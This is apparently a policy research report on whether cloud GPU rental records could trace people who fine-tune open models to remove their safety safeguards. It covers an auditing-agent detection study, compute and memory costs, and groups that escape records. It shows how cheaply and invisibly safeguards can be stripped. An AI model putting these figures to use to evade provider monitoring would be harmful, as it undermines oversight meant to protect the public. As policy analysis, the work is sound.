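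None of the experiments above compared harmful training data with harmless data. Wang and colleagues used the same public set of instructions throughout their main collection, so their recordings could not have shown a difference. The conclusion rests on the arithmetic, which is a strong basis for it. A provider might still notice some differences between datasets, such as the length of their examples. But length would be a poor indicator of purpose, because people remove refusals by training on ordinary questions and answers, much like those in many harmless datasets.

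Mixture-of-experts models are an exception in principle. They send each piece of text through only a few of their many specialised parts, and the text determines which ones. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers reconstructed users' text from these choices, so a provider that could observe the choices might learn something about a customer's training data. Ordinary monitoring is far too slow for this, since individual GPU operations last from microseconds to a few milliseconds. A provider that installed faster equipment for the purpose would in effect be reading the customer's text, which raises all the objections to opening the files.

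The distinction applies to inference too. A provider may be able to tell that a rented GPU is answering questions and estimate how busy it is. Whether the model refuses dangerous questions doesn't affect the bill and has very little effect on anything else the provider measures. Refusals are usually short, so a model that never refuses might generate longer answers, but a model used to write essays might do the same.

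### Managed services that receive the data

Tinker and other managed fine-tuning services receive the training data, so they can inspect it before training and test the model afterwards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists both among the existing defences and cites OpenAI and Microsoft as companies that use them. Some services also monitor how people use the finished model while it runs on the company's servers.

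Egler and colleagues tested how well a more thorough inspection could work. They gave an AI auditor access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor could query both versions, run safety tests and write its own programs before giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran the audit 20 times on each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models, all made through OpenAI's service.

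With every tool available, the auditor caught 56.2 percent of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When it could only read the training data, it caught 23.1 percent. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which no single training example looks harmful, and a service would probably catch cruder attempts more often. But the 56.2 percent figure is fragile, because each setting had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 percent rate means one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the auditor caught only 6.2 percent using every tool.

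Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The auditor sometimes detected this and gave an innocent customer's model a high score. A service may be right to warn the customer in such a case, but the score would be poor evidence of the customer's intent.

A managed service can still do far better than a provider of bare GPUs, because it can judge the content of a job and connect it to a paying account on the same day. Its records could help an investigator a great deal if the person they wanted had used such a service. Schulman was at Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker, when the audit study came out, but that doesn't establish that Tinker checks its customers' jobs this way. OpenAI, which is winding down its fine-tuning platform, only ever screened jobs for models on its own servers, where it also controls who can use the result. Somebody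 who wants to fine-tune a downloaded model without showing anyone the data can rent a bare GPU instead.

### Reasons not to open the files

Providers of bare GPUs could try to learn more about a job by examining what customers store on the machines, but their contracts generally rule this out. Under the terms Heim and colleagues reviewed in early 2024, providers would not access customers' data without permission unless they needed to keep the service running or the law required it. Providers also kept checks on their employees, such as records of who had accessed a customer's data and whether they were allowed to.

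Providers have good reasons to make these promises. The same cloud may hold hospital records, a company's unreleased products and the weights of a closed AI model. If the provider routinely read all of it, a dishonest employee or a hacker could too, and many customers would leave. Even close monitoring of a GPU's activity can expose details of a customer's work. Heim and colleagues thought that providers would need clear wording in their terms of service to take the most detailed measurements.

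Confidentiality already has exceptions. Heim and colleagues point to laws that require providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. For images already known to the authorities, software can do much of this by comparing files with a list, so no employee has to browse a customer's data. No comparable list exists for harmful fine-tuning, so someone would have to judge what a dataset would teach a model, which Egler and colleagues found hard even with full access. Such checks would intrude much more on customers' privacy and produce worse results.

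The exception for legal demands is more useful, because it lets an investigator with proper authority ask for one customer's files. But by the time they ask, the customer may have shut down the machine and deleted everything on it.

Encryption may eventually prevent providers from seeing what their customers run, even if they want to look. Confidential computing uses a protected area in the chip, called a trusted execution environment, to hide the customer's code and data from the company that owns the machine. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. It protects a hospital's data from the provider's technicians, and it could also protect customers abroad from a government that orders an American provider to hand over their data. The provider would still know how many hours the customer used the machine and should still be able to measure how much power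 it drew, but it could not supply readable files in response to a legal demand.

Heim and colleagues hoped that the same technology could support oversight. A customer could use it to prove one fact about a job, such as which dataset they trained on or how the model did in a safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 researchers were still developing such proofs, and nobody had fully tested them in commercial use. They would suit a large AI company that wants to show a regulator it has followed the rules, but someone who has trained a model to stop refusing requests has no reason to offer one.

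## How much compute it takes to fine-tune or run an open model

Fine-tuning many open models, though not the largest, realistically takes one GPU for an evening. The number of arithmetic operations determines how long the GPUs run, and therefore most of the bill, while the amount of memory needed determines which machines can do the job. A small fine-tuning job needs little arithmetic, so memory usually determines whether somebody has to rent a machine.

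### Counting operations

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a standard model uses each of its parameters in one multiplication and one addition. Running a model therefore takes about two operations per parameter for every token:

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training starts with the same forward calculation and then works backwards. For each layer of the model, the GPU calculates how the error would change if the layer's weights changed. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's input changed, because the layer before needs that result. Each of these costs about as much as the forward calculation, so the total is three times as high:

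training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives both rules. The rules leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. Attention takes more compute as the stretches get longer. In training a model of roughly 70 billion parameters, it takes as much compute as everything else combined when the stretches are around 64,000 tokens long, but adds only about 6 percent when they are 4,000 tokens long.

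### A company's documents

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion parameters on its own manuals, contracts and reports. The documents total 10 million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million English words, and the company makes one training pass through them.

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 40 percent of the peak, the job takes 10,500 seconds (2.9 GPU-hours).

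The 40 percent is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the software and the machine. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports just over 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second on a single GPU while training a 32-billion-parameter model, in an awkward set-up where the GPU constantly fetched weights from the computer's ordinary memory. At that speed, the company's job would take 4.7 hours.

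The number of passes through the data and the number of runs matter more. Many projects make two or three passes, which multiplies the compute by the same number, and few people get the settings right on the first run. A company that made three passes per run and ran the whole job five times would use about 44 GPU-hours. It could finish sooner by renting more chips. Eight H100s working together would complete one pass in about 22 minutes, plus the time to load the model.

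### Rental prices in late 2026

Silicon Data, which tracks compute prices, listed the H100 at $3.10 an hour in late November 2026 on its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page. At that rate, one pass through the company's documents costs about $9.

Other measures of the H100's hourly rental price differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals from GPU specialists in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, reported that the small provider Massed Compute listed the chip at $2.73. Nebius, a larger specialist, charged $2.95 in May and $4.50 from 1 October. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, took the increase as a sign of a deep shortage. Spheron, a provider that publishes its competitors' prices,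 lists AWS at about $6.88 per GPU for machines with eight GPUs.

| Price of an H100 | Date in 2026 | Per hour | Cost of 2.9 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massed Compute | 8 October | $2.73 | $8 |
| Completed rentals | 16 October | $2.74 | $8 |
| Silicon Data | Late November | $3.10 | $9 |
| Median advertised price | Mid-October | $3.53 | $10 |
| Nebius | From 1 October | $4.50 | $13 |
| AWS | 12 October | $6.88 | $20 |

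These prices move so much that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on them from 5 October. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) describes the futures as the first public reference price for AI compute. But the job costs no more than a restaurant meal even at the highest rate in the table.

Renting a cheaper chip does not necessarily make a job cheaper. Silicon Data reported a price of $1.64 an hour for the older A100, about half that of an H100, but the A100's peak speed is less than a third of the H100's. At the same 40 percent efficiency, the job would take 9.3 hours and cost about $15.

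Researchers have published similar costs for real projects. In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues reported in *s1* that they had trained a 32-billion-parameter open model on 1,000 examples to reason at greater length, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about seven GPU-hours, or $21 at the November 2026 price. The same month, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, made Sky-T1 by fine-tuning a model of the same size on 17,000 examples. They used eight H100s for 19 hours and put the cost at about $450. These figures cover only the final training run, not failed attempts, staff time or preparing the examples.

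Removing a model's safeguards costs about as much as harmless fine-tuning of the same size.

### Distance from the legal thresholds

The interim threshold for reporting under the 2023 executive order was 10^26 operations, about 24 million times the company's 4.2 × 10^18. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, reaching it would take about 69 million H100-hours and cost $215 million at Silicon Data's price. To reach the threshold by fine-tuning the same 70-billion-parameter model, the company would need about 240 trillion tokens of text. Meta trained the original Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion.

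The gap is so wide because fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the text needed to train a model from scratch. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 1.5 million times as many as the company's fine-tuning job. If a government cut the reporting threshold to a thousandth of its current level, it would still be 24,000 times the number of operations in that job.

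The November 2026 export rule limits the capacity of the chips, not the amount of computation done on them. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 TPP, so the limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s. A customer with one H100 uses 0.13 percent of the limit, whether they run it for three hours or a year.

The two limits are also far apart. At the assumed 40 percent efficiency, 760 H100s could do the company's fine-tuning in about 14 seconds but would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

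### Memory for running a model

A GPU works fastest when the whole model fits in its own memory, which is separate from the computer's ordinary memory. The basic formula is:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + working space

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, cuts this to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 140, 70 or 35 GB of memory for its weights at 16, 8 or 4 bits. An H100 can easily do the company's three hours of arithmetic, but it has only 80 GB of memory, so the model doesn't fit on it at 16 bits.

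Real models take slightly more space than the formula gives, partly because quantised files also store the scales that turn the rounded numbers back into usable ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists a model of about 30 billion parameters at 62 GB, 34 GB and 18 GB for the three sizes.

When a model runs, most of its working memory holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. How To Scale Your Model gives an example in which a fairly large model needs 8 GB of cache for one conversation of about 8,000 tokens, although many models use designs that need less. If a hundred people use a model at once, each conversation needs its own cache, but they all share one copy of the weights.

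Memory also limits speed. To generate one token, the GPU must read all the weights the model uses. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so with a 35 GB model it can generate at most about 95 tokens per second for one user. Its calculation speed alone would allow almost 3,000. A busy service gets closer to 3,000 by reading the weights once to generate tokens for many customers.

The cost of running a model depends heavily on how busy the machine is. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model on rented H100s costs $0.26 per million output tokens when the machine is always busy and $0.68 in more ordinary use. Someone who rents an H100 for private use pays for idle hours too. Leaving it on all month costs about $2,200 at Silicon Data's price.

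A private service of that kind would add much more to a provider's billing records than the fine-tuning that preceded it. The company's fine-tuning job takes an evening, whereas someone who keeps the altered model available on a rented machine is billed every day.

### Memory for fine-tuning

Training needs much more working space than running. In full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, the GPU has to store a gradient for each weight, the number that shows in which direction to change it. The usual training method, Adam, also keeps two running averages of past gradients for each weight, at higher precision. Yuan and colleagues add these up as follows:

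- 2 bytes for the weight;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 8 bytes for the two averages.

That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) counts 16 bytes, which would bring the total to 1,120 GB. The extra four bytes normally store a more precise copy of each weight, which many training programs keep because rounding would otherwise erase small changes. The company would have to rent 11 to 14 H100s to hold all this data, even though one could do the arithmetic in three hours.

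The table applies both formulas to open models of different sizes. It includes only the memory that grows with the number of parameters, so every job needs somewhat more than the table shows.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Full fine-tuning, 12 to 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 96–128 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | 360–480 GB |
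| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 840–1,120 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB | 1,440–1,920 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 33,600–44,800 GB |

Most of the additional memory holds activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the GPU needs again in the backward pass. Activation memory grows with the length of the examples and the number processed at once. Programs can save memory by storing only some activations and recalculating the rest. According to *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, this adds about 30 percent more computation and reduces activation memory by over 80 percent.

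#### Training a small set of added weights

LoRA and similar methods avoid most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged. A model stores its weights in large tables, and *LoRAFusion* (2025) gives the example of one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes this table and adds two thin ones, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together contain only about 131,000 numbers, 0.8 percent as many as the original. Multiplying the two thin tables produces a full-size table of adjustments, which the model adds to the frozen weights.

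The GPU has to store gradients and running averages only for the numbers it will change. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of this table takes 268 MB. With LoRA, the frozen table takes 34 MB, and the thin tables, with their gradients and running averages, take about 2 MB. *LoRAFusion* puts the overall memory saving at nearly eightfold.

LoRA's two thin tables cannot express every possible change to the big one. Some researchers find that full fine-tuning still works better for specialised subjects. LoRA also does little to reduce the memory used by activations, because the error still has to travel back through the whole model. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) found that LoRA brought the gradients and averages for a 7-billion-parameter model below 1 GB, while the activations still took up considerable space.

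LoRA also saves some arithmetic because the GPU can skip calculating how the frozen weights should change, which removes two of the six operations per parameter. If the program recalculates activations to save memory, that adds about two back, so the company's estimate of three GPU-hours is still reasonable.

Frozen weights can also be stored in a more compressed form, because training no longer has to make tiny changes to them. With 4-bit weights, the company's model takes 35 GB. LoRA's added parts might take another 9 GB, which leaves around 36 GB of an H100 for activations. The job then fits on one chip, though it would run somewhat slower because the GPU has to unpack the weights before using them.

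This combination, called QLoRA, dates from 2023. According to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), its inventors fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on a single GPU, using only 48 GB of memory. In October 2026, Massed Compute charged $0.97 an hour for the L40S, a newer GPU with that much memory, so 24 hours cost about $23.

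#### Full fine-tuning on one GPU

Two methods from 2026 show that even full fine-tuning no longer always needs a cluster. *TACO* (2026) replaces the Adam optimizer's running averages with a much smaller set of numbers. On a 13-billion-parameter model, this cut peak memory from 80.6 GB to 27.5 GB with similar accuracy and speed. It also made it possible to fully fine-tune models of 30 to 32 billion parameters on one H100, whose 80 GB of memory can hold little more than the weights of a model that size.

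Yuan and colleagues instead kept almost everything in the computer's ordinary memory and sent the weights to the GPU one layer at a time. With 1.5 TB of ordinary memory and one H200, which has 141 GB of its own memory, they trained models of up to 120 billion parameters. Their formula gives about the same limit, since 120 billion parameters at 12 bytes each take 1.44 TB.

Both methods make a customer's bill less informative. A provider that saw an order for one GPU might once have concluded that the customer could not be retraining all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, but by April 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption.

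### The largest open models

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have far more than 70 billion parameters. In early November, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, so anyone can run the model independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot reports on its Kimi product website that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Someone who wants the most capable model they can freely alter would therefore consider this one.

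K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and is the same size. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 896 experts and sends each token through only 16 of them, plus two that every token uses.

The number of operations depends on the active parameters. If the company adapted K3.1 Pro to its 10 million tokens of documents, it would need about:

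6 × (104 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP

That is only 1.5 times as much as for the 70-billion-parameter model, or 4.3 H100-hours at the same speed. Such models usually run less efficiently because the work is spread unevenly over many small parts, but even at a quarter of the speed the total would be 17 H100-hours.

The memory needed to run the model depends on all 2.8 trillion parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, so users get its published quality from a smaller file. At exactly half a byte per parameter, the weights would take 1.4 TB, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found that the download was 1.56 TB. That takes about a day and a half on a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

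The next table shows how many eight-GPU servers it takes just to hold the weights. The B300, one of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, has 288 GB of memory.

| Precision | Weights | Servers with eight H100s (640 GB) | Servers with eight B300s (2.3 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 9 | 3 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 5 | 2 |
| 4 bits, as released | 1.56 TB | 3 | 1 |

Hugging Face lists a Dell server with B300 chips as suitable for K3. With the model's weights loaded, the server would have more than 700 GB of memory left for conversations or, during fine-tuning, for LoRA's added weights and the activations.

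Silicon Data put the B300 at $7.59 an hour, so a server with eight would cost about $61 an hour. If each chip performed only the 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second assumed for an H100, fine-tuning on the company's documents would take about 33 minutes and cost about $33. A job that took ten times as long would cost about $330. An individual could therefore afford to fine-tune one of the strongest open models in the world, provided they can rent the server by the hour. The hourly price is below Runpod's default spending limit of $80, though a provider may ask more questions about an order for eight of its best chips than about an order for one H100.

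Full fine-tuning of K3.1 Pro, at 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, needs between 34 and 45 TB of memory, which would fill 420 to 560 H100s. Renting them would cost between $1,300 and $1,740 an hour, and few providers would supply that many chips without talking to the customer first. But the November export rule sets its capacity limit at 760 H100s, so a company could have enough memory to retrain every weight of the largest open models without reaching it.

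Keeping an altered model running costs more than making it. One B300 server rents for about $44,000 a month. Someone who only wants the published version can avoid renting a server by paying a provider for each token. Ornn cites counts of 18 to 22 companies selling this kind of access to each of several popular open models. These companies serve thousands of customers from one copy, which spreads the cost. An altered copy doesn't have those customers unless its maker attracts them or a provider agrees to host it.

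### Convenience and necessity

Renting is convenient but not necessary for models of up to about 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits, their weights fit in 18 GB, within the 24 GB of a high-end gaming card, which often leaves enough memory to fine-tune them with LoRA. The 2025 survey that describes QLoRA gives a figure of about 12 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. A rented H100 is faster and allows longer examples, but someone who didn't want to open a cloud account could use their own card and wait longer.

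Models of 70 to 120 billion parameters need 35 to 60 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. That is too much for almost any gaming card, but it fits on one data-centre or workstation GPU. For someone without such a GPU, renting one for a few dollars is by far the easiest option, though a person with enough money and patience could avoid renting by splitting the model across two or three cheaper cards.

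Sparse models in this middle group need less compute than their size suggests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters per token, so adapting it to 10 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^17 operations, less than a tenth of what a standard 70-billion-parameter model needs. A slow card with enough memory can do that overnight. Ornn found that the old A100 even produced output from this model more cheaply than the H100.

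Individuals almost have to rent hardware for K3.1 Pro and other models of its size, though large companies and well-equipped universities do not. The main alternative to renting is a server that keeps the weights in ordinary memory. Yuan and colleagues describe one whose memory speed is about 200 GB per second. At 4 bits each, K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters take up 52 GB, so the server could read them at most four times a second and generate about four tokens per second. K3.1 Pro often reasons at length before it answers, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than 40 minutes. Fine-tuning on such a machine would be even slower without a GPU to do the arithmetic.

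Customer records are therefore more likely to include people who alter the most capable open models than people who alter small ones. This helps investigators, since the most capable models are also likely to be the most dangerous without safeguards. But the pattern depends on how capable models of a given size are, and they keep improving. If a future 30-billion-parameter model can do what K3.1 Pro does today, a gaming card will be enough to alter it.

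## Who would not appear in rental records

Rental records leave out anyone who never rents from a provider required to keep them. That includes people who own a capable machine, download a model somebody else has altered, or can use a university's or employer's cluster, as well as customers of foreign providers. These groups overlap, so adding up their sizes would count some people twice. Researchers have measured only the supply of altered models in any detail.

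### Owners of capable machines

The best-equipped home users of 2026 have a top gaming card, a workstation card or a desktop computer whose processor and graphics chip share one large memory. Apple builds its computers this way and supplies software for fine-tuning on them, as Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a survey of altered open models. The enthusiasts' newsletter *The Hardware Stood Still* puts the memory limit for a single home machine at 128 GB, predicts it will stay there until at least the end of 2026, and describes people pooling several machines to exceed it.

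The table gives rough limits for models with 4-bit weights. The figures for running a model assume that the weights fill at most four-fifths of the memory. The fine-tuning figures are scaled up from the 48 GB that QLoRA needed for 65 billion parameters, with some memory reserved for the desktop's other software.

| Machine | Memory | Largest model it can run | Largest model it can fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
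| Top gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | About 50 billion parameters | About 40 billion |
| Workstation card | 96 GB | About 150 billion | About 130 billion |
| Large-memory desktop | 128 GB | About 200 billion | About 150 billion, slowly |

None of these machines has nearly enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Storing the model's weights alone would require 13 of the desktops.

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that the Korean company LG released in July 2025 scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models, had scored 75 percent the previous December. By August 2025, though, GPT-5 had reached 85 percent.

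The data behind that estimate end in August 2025. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its newer measurement, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), covers open-weight models of any size, including those that need a server. The best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

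If the 2025 estimate still holds, models that run on a gaming card reach a given level of capability about two to eight months after the largest open models do. On that basis, a model running on a gaming card might match today's K3.1 Pro by the summer of 2027. Rental records would therefore cover people working at any fixed level of capability only briefly.

Nobody has a good count of how many people alter or run open models on their own hardware at home, because developers receive no logs from downloaded models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quotes the head of Alice, an AI security company, as saying that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough to remove a model's safeguards. His company has a commercial interest in people seeing this as a danger, but the memory figures make his claim plausible for small models.

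### People who download an altered model

Once one person has altered a model and published it, anyone can download the result. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards were deliberately removed, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counts 8,164 copies of these models repackaged in compressed formats. The 3,471 models came from at least 1,055 producers, 61 percent of whom published only one.

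If every original came from one rental of one GPU, that would be between four and five rentals a day worldwide. The pace rose to about 338 originals a month from late 2025, after the work became easier, but that is still only about 11 rentals a day. People who alter a model and keep it to themselves would add an unknown number.

These models are hard to count, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of their use in cybercrime, calls finding them at scale the biggest barrier to research. 10a Labs had a language model sort 17,727 search results and threw out about 30 percent as irrelevant. Sokhansanj found 8,608 altered models and copies on the same site by September 2025, but selected them by their names, tags and descriptions, so some may still have their safeguards. Twenty of them were tested and complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests on average, against 19.2 percent for unmodified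 models, which suggests that most have lost their safeguards.

#### Downloads and users

Sokhansanj also counted 43.1 million downloads of these models. For comparison, a single popular 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with its safeguards in place, had 38.4 million.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use these models, explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including requests from automated programs. Someone who rents a new machine every evening may download the same model each time, while someone with their own gaming card may need to download it only once, so the total gives too much weight to people who rent. The total also misses copies that people share or get from other sites, and Hugging Face had no figures for about a tenth of the models.

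Even so, the users must greatly outnumber the people who do the fine-tuning. If each user accounted for a thousand downloads on average, which is almost certainly too many, there would still be about 43,000 users, compared with the 1,303 accounts that published the models. Identifying everyone behind those accounts would leave at least 97 percent of the users unknown.

Many of those accounts didn't alter anything either. The five most popular accounts served 60.6 percent of the downloads, and 10a Labs found that the biggest distributors mainly repackage other people's models. Only 24 percent of producers also do this. An altered model can therefore pass from a producer through an unconnected distributor to thousands of users, and the original rental record, if one exists, leads only to the producer.

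Using a model that someone else has altered is common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of other models account for 21 percent of downloads on Hugging Face. Most of these models have nothing to do with removing safeguards.

Most altered models also suit home computers. 10a Labs found that 41 percent have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and more than half of the models in Sokhansanj's survey came in a file format designed for consumer hardware. Uncompressed versions were still the most downloaded, but their users don't necessarily need bigger machines. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a gaming graphics card even at 16 bits.

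Some users need no suitable hardware of their own. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an altered model, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Of these applications, 110 connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with the model through a bot. The bot's operator might rent a GPU, but the cloud provider would have no record of the people chatting with the bot.

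### University, employer and government clusters

A doctoral student with access to a university cluster can fine-tune a model without renting anything. The 2024 proposal covered companies that provide computing to customers, so it probably would not have covered a university that lets its staff and students use its machines.

There is no public count of people with this kind of access, and any count would include many who never use an open model. Some of these clusters could hold even K3.1 Pro, and a job on one GPU would not stand out.

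The institution may know more than a cloud company would. Shared clusters usually run scheduling software that logs which user requested GPUs, how many and when, and the user is normally an employee or student whom the institution has already identified. An investigator who suspects a particular laboratory could find this information in its logs, but without a suspect would have to ask every laboratory. A government is also unlikely to open its own clusters to a foreign investigator.

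People with access to a computing cluster don't always use it. Sokhansanj, who has a post in the engineering department at Drexel University, tested altered models on a 96 GB machine rented from Lambda. This small example shows that a researcher with legitimate reasons can appear in rental records while many users of the same models do not.

### Customers of foreign providers

The market for rented GPUs is large and growing fast. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts the revenue of GPU specialists at more than $25 billion in 2025, including $9 billion in the last quarter. Synergy's headline figures do not separate American companies from foreign ones, so they don't directly measure how much of the market lies outside US rules.

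There is plenty of foreign capacity, however. According to ABI Research, the European provider Nscale plans to install about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Europe and the United States, and is targeting 100,000 GPUs at a Norwegian site by 2026. Individuals could rent less than these figures suggest, because Nscale is building much of this capacity under an agreement with Microsoft.

A small fine-tuning job needs so little compute that the exact foreign share hardly matters. If foreign specialists earned 1 percent of the $25 billion, at $3 per GPU-hour, they would have sold about 83 million GPU-hours, enough to run a job like fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a company's documents 28 million times. The person doing the job needs only one foreign provider that accepts small orders, such as Nebius in Amsterdam or E2E Networks in India.

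Customers who rent abroad may still have to identify themselves, as India's rules show, but American investigators would need help from the provider or its government to see the records.

### Where the model ran in known cases

Court papers and incident reports occasionally show where an AI model ran. The clearest example is a Wisconsin case in which prosecutors accuse a software engineer of making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion, an open image model. According to the Justice Department's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024), he had installed the model and add-ons by other users on his personal laptop. The brief does not connect the images with the work computer he had in the same home office.

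Instagram reported images he had allegedly sent to a 15-year-old, and investigators traced the account to his home internet connection. Prosecutors wrote that he was caught only because of this report, and that skilled offenders could keep running older models on their own computers "without detection".

No trial had tested the allegations when a federal appeals court ruled on part of the case in August 2026. The opinion, *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026), upholds the dismissal of the charge of possessing the images at home, because Supreme Court precedent protects private possession of obscene material that depicts no real child. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor remain.

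In a Missouri case, a rental record would not have helped police because the defendant had rented no GPU and the AI model ran on somebody else's computers. The Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026) says that he used an image-generation website, and that police seized his laptop after another customer in a coffee shop reported him.

Police learned of a third man when one of his adult victims reported threatening messages. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that data from his phone then revealed more victims and the extent of his AI use. In all three cases, investigators started with what a person had seen or a platform had detected, and found the evidence of AI use on a seized device.

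Three cases are too few to show where offenders usually run their models, and people who send images to strangers are easier to catch than those who don't. The cases also concern images rather than text. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Image models tend to be much smaller than language models, so Sokhansanj considers home use much more typical of image models.

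In the best-documented case involving a language model, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that emails to government officials carried malware called LAMEHUG. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, attributes the malware to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the Ukrainian team's finding that the malware sent requests to an open Alibaba model through Hugging Face's hosted service, and the model returned commands to run on the infected computer.

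The hackers therefore used an open model without running it themselves or renting a GPU. Any useful record would have been in the hosted service's logs. But those logs would have shown the victims' IP addresses rather than the hackers', because the requests would have come from the victims' computers.

### Reasons to rent anyway

Even so, a defender of customer records could argue that the people of most concern will still rent cloud hardware. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Those actors may want more computing power than a gaming graphics card provides.

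Speed is a weak reason to rent GPUs for a small job. Eight rented H100s can finish in 22 minutes what a home machine does overnight, but an overnight delay would matter to few people planning a crime.

Large operations are more likely to need rented GPUs. A gaming card can handle only a few long conversations at once, whereas a fraud operation might want to run thousands. Its operators would need many GPUs for weeks or months, which would show in a provider's billing records.

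The strongest reason to rent hardware is the quality of the largest models. Sokhansanj found that altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied with unsafe requests as often as those with 70 billion, but the test measured compliance, and a model that complies can still give bad advice. An attacker doing difficult work, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, has good reason to want the most capable model available.

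The most capable actors have the most alternatives to renting directly. A state can use its own cluster, and APT28 didn't need one. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude went through resellers. Customer records are more likely to identify a small criminal group or an ambitious amateur who wants the strongest open model now, has no access to an institution's machines, and rents from an American provider for convenience.

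## What investigators could learn, and what stricter rules would add

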